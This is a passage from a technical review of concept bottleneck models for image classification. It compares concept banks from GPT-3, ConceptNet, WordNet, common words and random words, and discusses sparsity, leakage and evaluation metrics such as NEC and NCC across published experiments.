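Zhao and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 bank in which deer and horses share "hooves", cars and trucks share "headlights", and only birds have "a beak". The next table gives averages over 11 datasets for models that all use the same CLIP image encoder.

| Model | Concept lists | Accuracy | Concepts | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | One per class | 72.8% | 7,900 | 51.6% |
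| Label-free CBM | One for all classes | 72.9% | 718 | 55.2% |
| PS-CBM | Partially shared | 78.3% | 545 | 59.0% |

CEA, or concept-efficient accuracy, is a measure that Zhao and colleagues introduce to penalise large banks:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^0.25.

Here m is the number of concepts and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish all the classes. For CUB's 200 species, k is 8. LaBo uses 10,000 concepts for CUB, so log_8 10,000 = 4.43, and the fourth root of that is 1.45. Dividing LaBo's accuracy of 66.8% by 1.45 gives a CEA of 46.1%. The exponent of 0.25 is their own choice. CEA counts every concept in the bank, but a person reading an explanation sees only the concepts with nonzero weight for one class.

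PS-CBM's lead in accuracy shrinks with a stronger image encoder, to 87.4% against 85.6% for LaBo and 83.0% for the Label-free CBM. The lead also doesn't come from sharing alone, because PS-CBM's candidates come from a newer language model that receives images. Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test by changing only the sharing within their own system, and partial sharing did better than both alternatives in accuracy and CEA.

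The way PS-CBM labels images may account for some of its accuracy. Because "a beak" belongs only to birds, an image of another class can't have that label even if it shows a beak. A neuron can therefore learn "a beak" largely by recognising birds, which is a form of leakage. Accuracy rises sharply when K goes from 0 to 1, which allows each class one concept of its own. This may be because classes need distinctive features, or because such a concept can serve as a substitute for the class label. Shi and colleagues also make concept labels depend on the class, since they run an object detector on each training image only for the concepts of that image's class.

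PS-CBM is also much more sensitive to its cutoff than the Label-free CBM is to its filters. Raising the cutoff from 0.20 to 0.25 lowers average accuracy from 78.4% to 72.7%. At 0.30, only 145 concepts remain and accuracy is 57.6%. The same cutoff determines which concepts stay and which images get a label, so a high value removes training labels as well as concepts.

Wang and Paschke separate unrelated classes with a decision tree. They group classes whose images have similar CLIP vectors, then give each branching point a small set of concepts. To choose these concepts, they train a classifier on the candidates' scores, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keep the concepts with the largest total weight. One branching point might separate animals from vehicles, and one further down might separate cats from dogs. A concept such as "doors" can then help rule out vehicles without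 affecting the choice between a cat and a dog.

The model multiplies the probabilities along the path to each class and adjusts the product with a learned factor. If it gives "animal" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" a probability of 0.8 given "animal", the product for "cat" is 0.72. If it gives "animal" only 0.1, the product for "cat" cannot exceed 0.1, even if the concepts further down the path strongly indicate a cat.

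## Comparisons of concept sources on the same task

Published accuracies rarely show which source of concepts is better, because the systems also train their classifiers differently. A fair test would change only the source. For example, Yang and colleagues report that LaBo, which uses concepts from GPT-3, is 13.1 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-100 than the Post-hoc CBM, which uses concepts from ConceptNet. But LaBo also has about ten times as many concepts per class and trains its final layer differently. The difference falls to 9.1 points if the Post-hoc CBM's accuracy is taken from the final version of its paper, which reports 60.0%.

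### GPT-3 and ConceptNet in the same pipeline

Oikarinen and colleagues ran such a test with the Label-free CBM. They replaced GPT-3's candidates with terms from ConceptNet, retrieved as in the Post-hoc CBM, and applied the same filters. Because ConceptNet works best with common single words, they split longer class names into separate words. For "great white shark", they looked up "great", "white" and "shark" and put all the results into the bank.

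The last column shows how much accuracy varied when they trained the GPT-3 version three times.

| Dataset | GPT-3 | ConceptNet | Difference | Standard deviation (GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 86.30% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | 63.62% | 1.51 | 0.12 |
| Places365 | 43.68% | 42.49% | 1.19 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet | 71.95% | 71.52% | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| CUB | 74.31% | 2.19% | 72.12 | 0.29 |

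GPT-3 is ahead on all five datasets, but the two sources are effectively tied on CIFAR-10, where the GPT-3 model from the filter test reached 86.26%, slightly less than the ConceptNet model. The differences on CIFAR-100, Places365 and ImageNet are also small, but they are more than eight times the standard deviation, so retraining alone is unlikely to explain them.

The differences may still come from the queries rather than the sources, since only the GPT-3 prompts cover a class's typical surroundings. This matters most for Places365, whose classes are places. People recognise a kitchen largely by the objects in it, and the natural way to find those objects in ConceptNet is to search for AtLocation triples that end in "kitchen". Oikarinen and colleagues did not try this, so nobody knows how much of the 1.19 points it would recover.

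The test also helps explain why the Label-free CBM is more accurate than the Post-hoc CBM. On the CIFAR datasets, both use the same CLIP image encoder. With ConceptNet's concepts, the Post-hoc CBM reached 60.0% on CIFAR-100 and the Label-free CBM 63.62%. Switching the Label-free CBM to GPT-3's concepts raised its accuracy to 65.13%. Of the 5.1-point gap, about 3.6 points therefore come from other differences between the systems and 1.5 from the new concepts. On CIFAR-10, the other differences account for 3.0 points and the new concepts for 0.1.

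### The failure on bird species

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the collapse on CUB to class names that are too specific for ConceptNet, such as "Groove billed Ani", a black bird of the cuckoo family. Splitting the name doesn't help much, since "groove" leads to carpentry or music. Two other classes in the dataset, "Tennessee Warbler" and "Kentucky Warbler", differ after splitting only in the name of a US state, which doesn't describe a bird's plumage.

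This explains why the model's accuracy was low, but not why it was only 2.19%. Guessing among 200 species gives 0.5%, and a model could reach 2.19% by recognising four or five species and missing all the others. Many of the species names contain ordinary words, such as "red" in "Red headed Woodpecker", for which ConceptNet has many entries. The underlying network classified these birds with 76.70% accuracy. Since even random directions in a network's representation can preserve much of its accuracy, a few hundred irrelevant concepts should have done better than 2%. Perhaps hardly any concepts passed the filters, but Oikarinen and colleagues do not report how many did.

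A fairer query might have started with the genus or another broader group. Suppose a classifier always recognises which of Xie and colleagues' 70 bird categories a photograph belongs to, then guesses at random among the species in that category. If all 200 species have the same number of test images, the classifier gets the equivalent of one species right per category, whatever the category's size, so its expected accuracy is 70/200, or 35%. A real model could do better because scores for a shared concept such as "long beak" still vary between species, but its concepts would describe only the group.

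Searching ConceptNet for synonyms, including scientific names, would help if it stores a bird under a different name from the one in CUB. But this would probably add few visible features, because ConceptNet has little specific information about rare things under any name.

A specialist graph looks more promising. CUB's own attributes could easily form one, with triples that link each species to a belly colour or beak shape. The Post-hoc CBM reached 58.8% with 112 of these attributes. It is a different system, so its result is not directly comparable with GPT-3's 74.31%, but it shows that structured facts about birds can support a usable classifier. The 2.19% result is therefore weak evidence of what knowledge graphs in general could contribute.

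Yang and colleagues provide another comparison on CUB, between LaBo and CompDL, an earlier model whose class descriptions came from human experts. In this comparison, both models train a linear layer on scores from the same version of CLIP. With one training image per species, LaBo reached 35.1% accuracy and CompDL 13.6%. With all the training images, they reached 71.8% and 52.6%.

GPT-3 can't account for the whole gap, because LaBo also applies a softmax, a function that makes the final layer's weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. In a separate test on 11 datasets, removing the softmax lowered LaBo's average accuracy by 10.4 points with one image per class and by 4.4 points with all the images.

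### GPT-3 against Wikipedia and WordNet

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet banks from Wikipedia sentences and WordNet definitions. These banks allow a more direct comparison because LaBo processed all three sources in the same way. The table gives ImageNet accuracy by number of training images per class.

| Source | 1 image | 4 images | 16 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 51.09% | 62.94% | 72.60% | 83.97% |
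| Wikipedia | 48.76% | 63.00% | 73.07% | 84.07% |
| WordNet | 49.37% | 64.10% | 73.35% | 83.93% |

Concepts from GPT-3 perform best only when there is one training image per class. Before training, LaBo gives each concept a higher weight for the class whose description it came from. One image is too little to correct bad initial weights, so it matters whether the concept describes the class. With more images, the classifier can learn which concepts are useful for which classes, and their source matters less.

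Crowd workers, however, judged that GPT-3's concepts described photographs of their classes more often than the concepts from Wikipedia or WordNet did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the other two banks reached similar accuracy because their concepts resemble the class names. As evidence, they give a two-dimensional plot of the text vectors for the class names and each class's top concept, where the Wikipedia and WordNet concepts overlap more with the names than GPT-3's do. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort distances, but the explanation is plausible for WordNet because a dictionary definition usually begins with the category a thing belongs to.

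The WordNet bank may also have been much smaller than the GPT-3 bank. A definition is often a single sentence, which is unlikely to yield the 50 phrases per class that LaBo selects by default. Yang and colleagues do not report the sizes. If the WordNet bank was smaller, its definitions matched GPT-3's accuracy with fewer concepts. The definitions were also free, while GPT-3's sentences cost about $0.20 per class.

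### Scoring concepts without a classifier

Researchers can also compare concept banks before training anything. Ahmad and Ivanov (2024), in *Automating high-quality concept banks*, used text-only and image-text models to measure how well concepts match their class labels. For both CIFAR datasets, concepts from a language model scored higher than those from ConceptNet. Ahmad and Ivanov also found that the image-text models captured this match better than the text-only models did.

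That second finding makes sense. "Loyal" is close to "dog" in text because people often write about loyal dogs, but a measure that uses images may be able to tell "loyal" from "furry".

With or without images, a measure of this kind gives high scores to concepts that nearly repeat the label. "Canine" would probably score higher for "dog" than "tail" would, although "tail" explains more. Concepts can also score well without separating the classes. For example, "four legs" would score well for dogs, cats, deer and horses.

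ConceptNet may also have lost points for entries that do little harm in practice. Terms like "chap" and "artwork" would lower the average match for "dog", but a sparse final layer can give them a weight of zero. This could be why ConceptNet scores lower on Ahmad and Ivanov's measure for CIFAR-10 but ties with GPT-3 in accuracy. Their result supports the view that a language model's raw list is cleaner, but it does not establish that a classifier built on that list would be better.

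### Common English words against generated concepts

A list not written for the task can do better than generated concepts. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) compared the 20,000 most common English words with concepts from a language model on four ImageNet classifiers.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | Common words | Generated concepts |
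|---|---|---|---|
| Swinv2-Base | 84.11% | 82.60% | 80.34% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84.06% | 82.80% | 80.24% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.50% | 86.40% | 84.03% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.07% | 79.30% | 76.37% |

The common words are ahead by 2.3 to 2.9 points. Sammani and colleagues blame the generated concepts, which they say introduce spurious and invented associations. But their method for turning a classifier into a CBM suggests another explanation. It works in three steps:

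1. A sentence encoder turns the class names into vectors. A small network learns to map the classifier's image features into the same space, so that an image's similarities to the class names reproduce the original classifier's probabilities.
2. The same encoder turns each concept into a vector. Its similarity to the mapped image is the concept score.
3. The similarity between a concept and a class name becomes the weight in the final layer, which therefore needs no training.

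Let f be the mapped image vector, c_j the vector of concept j and u_k the vector of class name k. The score for class k is

y_k = Σ (f · c_j)(c_j · u_k) = fᵀ G u_k, with G = Σ c_j c_jᵀ,

where both sums run over all concepts. If G is the identity matrix, the score is simply f · u_k, the same as without any concepts. The same holds if G is a multiple of the identity, since that scales all class scores equally. The closer G comes to this, the better the CBM preserves the original predictions.

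A two-dimensional example shows what this means for the choice of words. Let f = (0.6, 0.8), and let the class vectors be (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. With two concepts at (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is the identity, A scores 0.6, B scores 0.8, and the model predicts B. Adding a second concept at (1, 0) doubles A's score to 1.2, so the model now predicts A, even though the new concept only repeats a direction already in the bank.

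Thousands of common words from every area of life probably cover the encoder's 384-dimensional space more evenly than phrases about the features of ImageNet's classes do. The common words would then have an advantage even if none of them described the images. The experiment can't separate this effect from the quality of the generated concepts. The advantage may disappear in systems that train the final layer, because training can reduce the weight of repeated concepts.

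The two banks probably also differ in size. Sammani and colleagues start with 20,000 common words, then remove class names, their component words, synonyms and broader categories. They do not give the size of the generated bank alongside the results, but elsewhere they use the Label-free CBM's ImageNet bank, which has about 4,500 concepts. If they used it here too, the list of common words could be up to four times as long.

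Higher accuracy did not always come with better explanations. For the duck called a drake, the top concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the encoder associates the word with the musician Drake. For the African grey, a parrot, they included "Tanzania" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues acknowledge that such unrelated concepts appear much less often with the Label-free CBM's bank.

They also point out that such errors make up only about 0.01% of the class score. But when 20,000 concepts contribute to a score, the average share is 0.005%, so a small share is normal in this model. A short list of top concepts therefore accounts for very little of the prediction.

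Sammani and colleagues also gave the common words to five earlier systems. With the same CLIP image encoder, their ImageNet accuracies ranged from 59.6% to 72.9%. Changing the system thus changed accuracy by up to 13 points, while changing the words within one system changed it by less than three.

### Bank size, sparsity and the age of the language model

Changing only the size of a concept bank can affect accuracy as much as changing its source. When Yang and colleagues increased LaBo's bank from 10 to 50 concepts per class, average accuracy with one training image per class rose by 5.0 points. In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues raise the related concern that part of CLIP's gain from adding generated descriptions to class names may come from combining many versions of a text, whatever the added words mean.

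Oikarinen and colleagues do not report the size of their ConceptNet banks. If the banks were about as large as the Post-hoc CBM's, ConceptNet supplied more concepts than GPT-3 on CIFAR-10, where the two tied, and fewer on CIFAR-100, where ConceptNet scored 1.5 points lower. The smaller bank could then explain part of that difference.

Sparsity affects accuracy even more. The next table compares the GPT-3 version's lead over ConceptNet with the accuracy it gained without the limit on nonzero weights per class.

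| Dataset | Gain from removing the sparsity limit | Lead of GPT-3 over ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.80 | 1.51 |
| Places365 | 4.57 | 1.19 |
| ImageNet | 2.14 | 0.43 |

On all four datasets, the limit on concepts per class matters more than the source of the concepts. A comparison between a sparse model and a dense one can therefore easily favour the wrong concept bank. Sammani and colleagues' method has no such limit, so every concept contributes to every class and a long list does not reduce accuracy. Their result may not hold for a model that can use only 30 concepts per class.

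The tests also use different encoders. The Label-free CBM depends on CLIP, so a concept is useful only if CLIP can detect it. Sammani and colleagues use a text-only encoder, so a concept's relation to the class name matters more than its appearance. The same concept list could therefore do well in one system and badly in the other.

The language models in these tests are old. Oikarinen et al. and Yang et al. both used text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3. Even in 2026, Shi et al. used an older model, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the ConceptNet comparison with a current model.

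Yang and colleagues generated ImageNet concepts with four sizes of GPT-3. With one training image per class, accuracy was 43.12% using the smallest model's concepts and 51.09% using the largest's. With all the training images, it was 83.96% and 83.97%, respectively. A better language model may therefore make little difference when labelled images are plentiful.

The design of the Label-free CBM also limits how much better concepts could improve its accuracy. Its concept scores and class scores are both linear functions of the original network's features, so it can hardly become more accurate than that network's linear classifier, which reached 76.13% on ImageNet and 76.70% on CUB. With GPT-3's concepts, it is already within 4.2 points of that classifier on ImageNet and 2.4 points on CUB. A rerun with only a few training images per class would leave more room for concepts from a current language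 model to improve accuracy.

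## Why high accuracy does not show that the concepts are good

Concept banks from ConceptNet and GPT-3 lead to similar accuracy on several datasets, and in one system a list of common English words did better than generated concepts. These results could mean that all the lists are good, or that the final layer hardly depends on what the concepts mean. Linear algebra shows how the second can happen.

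### Rebuilding a classifier from any concepts

Let z be an image vector with d entries and T a matrix with one concept vector per row, so that the concept scores are s = Tz. Let V be the weights of an ordinary linear classifier that works directly on z and gives the class scores Vz. If the concept vectors span all d dimensions, T has rank d, and its pseudoinverse

T⁺ = (TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀ

turns the concept scores back into the image vector, because T⁺s = T⁺Tz = z. A final layer with the weights VT⁺ therefore gives

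VT⁺s = Vz.

This is the original classifier, so its prediction for each image is unchanged. The derivation uses only the directions of the concept vectors, not their names.

Suppose d is 2 and the class "robin" has the weights (2, 0), so its score is twice the first entry of z. The concept vectors are (1, 1) for "red breast" and (1, −1) for "thin beak". For z = (3, 1), the concept scores are 4 and 2. If both concepts have a weight of 1, the class score is 4 + 2 = 6, which equals 2 × 3. These weights reproduce the class score for every image, and would do so even if the two vectors stood for "mortgage" and "gearbox". Other vectors also work. With (1, 2) and (0, 1), the concept scores are 5 and 1, and the weights 2 and −4 give 6.

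Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. They trained two linear CBMs on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. One used random strings such as "mdacdbud" as concepts, and the other used words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law. Both classified more than 85% of the images correctly.

The formula of Sammani and colleagues is closely related. If the rows of U are the class vectors, their untrained final layer has the weights UTᵀ, whereas training could arrive at

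UT⁺ = UG⁻¹Tᵀ,

where G = TᵀT is the Gram matrix of the concepts. The factor G⁻¹ corrects the distortion that an uneven bank introduces. In the example, the vectors (1, 2) and (0, 1) give the untrained weights (2, 0) instead of (2, −4), and the class vector (2, 0) effectively becomes (2, 4).

### How many concepts this takes

An exact reconstruction needs at least d concepts. The table compares d with the size of the Label-free CBM's banks.

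| Dataset | Network under the concepts | d | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP's ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 128 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP's ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 824 |
| CUB | ResNet-18 | 512 | 211 |
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,202 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 4,505 |

Only the banks for Places365 and ImageNet are large enough. LaBo has 10,000 concepts for CUB, far more than the 768 dimensions of its CLIP vectors. But its softmax allows only positive weights, so they cannot equal VT⁺, which normally contains negative ones.

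A smaller bank can still come close. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove that with k < d random concept vectors, the expected squared error in reproducing a class score is at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²,

where w is the class's original weight vector and λ is the largest variance of the image vectors in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero at k = d. For a bank of CUB's size, with 211 concepts and 512 dimensions, it is 59% of its value without any concepts.

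The number needed may be even smaller. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that a network's image vectors tend to occupy far fewer than d dimensions. If they all lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random concept vectors are enough to recover them exactly.

Sparsity is the main obstacle to such a reconstruction. The weights VT⁺ are usually all nonzero, so every ImageNet class would use all 4,505 concepts. The Label-free CBM allows about 30 per class, and 30 vectors span at most 30 of the 2,048 dimensions. However, the final layer can use a different 30 for each class from thousands of candidates, so a large bank still helps.

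Filtering weakens the argument less. Deleting near-duplicate concepts shortens the list but removes little information about the image, because near-duplicates add hardly any new directions. The filter that compares each neuron with CLIP weakens the argument more than deleting near-duplicates does, because it ties the score to the concept's name, at least as far as CLIP can detect what the name refers to.

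Tapli and colleagues instead change the part of the model that computes the concept scores. They place a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, between two linear layers, so the whole model no longer reduces to one matrix. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings then lowered ImageNet100 accuracy by about 25 points, but had almost no effect on the linear version's accuracy.

The change also reduced accuracy with relevant concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27%. Training the final layer to imitate an ordinary linear classifier raised accuracy to 85.56%, but the layer might also learn to use class information that the concept names do not cover. Tapli and colleagues say models trained this way still need to be checked for leakage.

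### What else a concept score can contain

The rank argument concerns leakage across a whole bank, where each score contains a little information about the image and all the scores together contain everything the classifier needs. A single score can also leak. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to the training objective, which requires a score to predict its concept but not to exclude other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still meet the objective.

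Suppose a model gives robins a score of 0.91 for "red breast" and another red-breasted species 0.94. Both scores indicate a red breast, but a final layer with a large weight on this concept can use the difference to tell the species apart. A user would take "red breast" as the reason for the classification, although both species have one.

Leakage also undermines interventions. To switch a concept off or on, researchers often replace its score with a very low or very high value from the training data, such as the 5th or 95th percentile. This also erases any other information the score carried, so the prediction may change for reasons unrelated to the concept.

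Almudévar and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises any part of a concept's score that can't be predicted from its true value. In the example, this term would push both scores towards the same number. But the method needs a label for every concept in every image, and researchers who take their concepts from ConceptNet or a language model don't have these labels.

### Random words as a baseline

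If concept names matter, meaningless ones should lower accuracy. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this for zero-shot classification, in which CLIP assigns an image to the class with the most similar text, without training on examples of the task. Earlier work had added descriptions from GPT-3 to the class names, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape", and averaged the similarities over all descriptions of a class. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters.

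| Text for each class | Average accuracy on eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.34% |
| Class name and GPT-3 descriptions | 58.56% |
| Class name and random words and characters | 58.57% |

With two other versions of CLIP, the GPT-3 descriptions were ahead by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over many versions of a prompt. Accuracy fell when only the best-matching description of each class was used instead of the average, which supports their explanation, because a relevant description should have helped most in that case.

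Despite this result, the meaning of added words can affect CLIP's accuracy. Naming the general subject, such as "land use" for satellite images, raised accuracy on those images from 40.78% to 48.86%. The test also differs from a CBM because every text contains the class name and no final layer is trained. The result is therefore better evidence against judging descriptions by accuracy than against any particular concept bank.

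Wang and Paschke ran the equivalent test on CBMs, using random phrases from an English dictionary as concepts. All the banks for a given dataset were the same size, and none of the models had a sparsity penalty. Their CLIP vectors have 512 dimensions, so every bank was too small to reconstruct them exactly.

| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | ConceptNet | Language model | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
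| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20% | 91.15% | 90.93% | 94.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50% | 68.98% | 70.98% | 77.53% |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.15% | – | 84.62% | 95.00% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.23% | – | 65.13% | 71.68% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78% | 71.07% | 69.86% | 75.25% |

On the two CIFAR datasets and TinyImageNet, neither ConceptNet nor the language model beats random phrases by more than 2.5 points. ConceptNet does better than the language model on two of the three datasets and worse on the other, although the two systems also train their final layers differently. But on CUB, the language model's concepts beat random phrases by 12.9 points. Telling similar birds apart probably depends on a few specific directions in CLIP's space, which random phrases are less likely to cover.

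Wang and Paschke express the advantage as a percentage of the random bank's accuracy. For the language model's concepts, the advantage is 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 24.7% on CUB. It rises to 19.8% and 39.5% with their own tree-shaped model, which uses only a few concepts at each branching point. Since the tree model draws on the same candidate concepts, the measure depends heavily on the classifier and is useful for comparing two concept sources only when both are tested with the same classifier design.

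Schmalwasser and colleagues also found that concepts from Broden, ConceptNet and GPT-3 all performed only marginally better on CIFAR-100 than the same number of random directions.

### Comparing models at equal sparsity

Random concepts do worse when each class can use only a few of them. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts,

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in W) / (number of classes).

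In the invented example of the robin and the crow, "robin" has two nonzero weights and "crow" has three, so the NEC is 2.5.

To reach a chosen NEC, Srivastava and colleagues relax the sparsity penalty step by step until the final layer has about the right number of weights, then delete the smallest weights to match the number exactly. They recommend an NEC of 5, which is low enough for a person to check. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5 for four models that use CLIP's ResNet-50. Their own model, VLG-CBM, learns its concepts from labels that the object detector Grounding DINO assigns.

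| Dataset | Random directions | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 78.69% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.52% | 56.52% | 44.82% | 65.73% |
| CUB | 25.37% | 31.35% | 41.97% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet | 18.04% | 52.88% | 24.27% | 59.74% |

At this sparsity, random directions are far behind on most of the datasets. The ranking of the established systems also changes. In their own papers, LaBo reaches 86.82% on CIFAR-100 and the Label-free CBM reaches 65.13%, but with the same encoder and five concepts per class, the Label-free CBM leads by almost 12 points. LaBo was not designed for a sparse final layer, so the reversal is better evidence of how many concepts it needs than of whether they are true.

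Random directions can be more accurate than a concept bottleneck model (CBM) even when the NEC is limited. When Srivastava and colleagues used a ResNet-18 already trained to classify CUB's 200 bird species, random directions reached 68.91% accuracy with five concepts per class, compared with 53.51% for the Label-free CBM. Because of that training, almost any direction in the network's representation probably carries information about the species.

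They also tested whether the five largest weights explain a model's decisions. On CUB, deleting all other weights changed 49% of the Label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. An explanation that lists only the top five concepts can therefore omit concepts that determined the prediction.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the NEC has a drawback when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total. But images of the same class can look very different, such as peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field, so a class may need many concepts even if each image involves only a few.

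They therefore count the concepts behind each class score for each image. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to a chosen share of the total, usually 95%, averaged over images and classes. For the robin, the contributions were 2.7, 0.3 and 0. The largest is 90% of the total, so it takes two concepts to reach 95%. It also takes two for the crow, so the NCC for this image is 2, while the NEC is 2.5.

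De Santis and colleagues used this measure and found a serious problem in VLG-CBM. Its detector looks for a concept only in training images of the classes whose prompts produced that concept. The model can therefore score the concept by recognising the class, as PS-CBM can with "a beak".

On CUB, VLG-CBM using random words as concepts nearly matched the original network's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5. When De Santis and colleagues instead labelled every concept on all images, accuracy fell considerably for both real and random concepts, and real concepts did only slightly better than random ones at low NCC. VLG-CBM's high accuracy at an NEC of 5 may therefore be due in large part to leakage. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the NCC does not eliminate leakage either, since random words still do much better than guessing.

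### Measuring a bank before training

Tapli and colleagues propose a measure that needs no classifier. They reason that a good bank should produce a few strong responses to an image rather than many similar ones. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores and use a softmax to convert them into shares p that add up to 1. They then average the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ p log p, over all images. If all 100 shares are equal, H is log 100, or 4.605. Lower values mean that the shares are concentrated in fewer concepts. In a second version, they first average the scores over each class, to measure how selective the bank is for classes rather than for single images.

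The table gives the first version on ImageNet100. CLIP, SAIL, FLAIR and SigLIP are models that compare images with text. The relevant concepts come from GPT-3.

| Bank | CLIP | SAIL | FLAIR | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 4.479 | 3.660 | 4.545 | 4.494 |
| Roman law terms | 4.480 | 4.504 | 4.511 | 4.534 |
| Random strings | 4.555 | 4.565 | 4.565 | 4.522 |

SAIL clearly separates the relevant concepts from the Roman law terms. The relevant concepts have an entropy of 3.660, equivalent to an even spread over about 39 concepts, while the Roman law terms have an entropy of 4.504, equivalent to about 90. With CLIP, both sets are equivalent to about 88, and with FLAIR the Roman law terms score better than the relevant concepts.

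Tapli and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that the measure consistently separates relevant from irrelevant concepts. In 4 of the 12 combinations of three datasets and four encoders, the Roman law terms had lower entropy than the relevant concepts. One of these was CUB with CLIP, where the relevant concepts were the expert attributes and scored 4.456, against 4.422 for Roman law.

SAIL's scores vary more widely than the other models' scores, which may be why it works best here. But if this measure, computed with CLIP, barely separates GPT-3's concepts from legal vocabulary, it is unlikely to rank a GPT-3 bank against a ConceptNet bank reliably. Low entropy doesn't show that the concepts are good explanations either, since a bank that just repeats the class names would probably have low entropy too.

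### Checking scores against known concepts

A more direct test is to compare the scores with what the images show. Debole and colleagues did this on three datasets with human or computer-generated concept labels: CUB, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and Shapes3D (computer-generated objects). On CelebA, the models predicted a person's gender from 39 other attributes, and on Shapes3D, they predicted whether the picture contained a red pill.

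The automatic labels already matched the true concepts poorly on two of the three datasets. On CelebA, the best labels came from LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, with a precision of 69% and a recall of 67%. On Shapes3D, LLaVA's precision and recall were both only 13%. Grounding DINO found 64% of the true concepts there, but only 18% of its labels were right.

They then trained several CBMs with the same vocabulary and tested each model's class and concept predictions. F1, which combines precision and recall, measures the class predictions, and the area under the ROC curve measures the concept predictions. The leakage score ranges from 0 to 1.

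| Dataset | Concept labels for training | Class F1 | Concept score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | True labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3D | CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| CelebA | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
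| CUB | CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On all three datasets, the Label-free CBM predicts the classes about as well as or better than the model with true or human labels, but its concept scores are much worse. Guessing would normally give an area of 0.5, so values as low as 0.25 are hard to interpret on their own, but the gap between the models is too large to dismiss.

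To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. They train one linear classifier on the true values and another on the model's scores, using the first concept, then the first two, and so on. Leakage is the average amount by which the second classifier outperforms the first, scaled so that the maximum is 1. For example, if a classifier can predict gender from the model's scores for attributes that correlate only weakly with gender, those scores must contain information beyond the attributes themselves.

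The low leakage values on CUB are weak evidence that the model leaks little. The voted attributes nearly identify the species by themselves, so the model's scores can hardly predict the species better than the attributes do, however much they leak. Debole and colleagues also caution that a model with poor class predictions will appear to leak less.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether a trained final layer can hide bad concepts. They used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which shape, colour and texture determine one of 36 classes. After training a CBM as usual, they replaced its final layer with an ideal one that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. If the concept scores are right, the model should also classify accurately with the ideal layer.

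| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, ideal layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% of them wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained layer solves the task almost perfectly in every row, so class accuracy doesn't reflect the differences between the concepts. Grounding DINO's result is the most extreme, since guessing would give about 3%. It rarely detected the concepts in these artificial pictures. Most concepts are absent from any given picture, so a model can be right 85% of the time by nearly always predicting "absent", but those predictions give the ideal layer almost no information.

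Schmalwasser and colleagues found a way to predict how poorly concepts learned from a separate set of images will transfer to a task, without concept labels for that task. They train a classifier to distinguish the separate images from the task's own images. The more easily it does so, the worse the concepts transfer, with a correlation above 0.9 on Elements.

For automatic labels, they suggest measuring how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the network's features. This measure is less convincing as a way to rank the labels, because Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), yet its concepts did worst with the ideal layer.

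### Telling two concept sources apart

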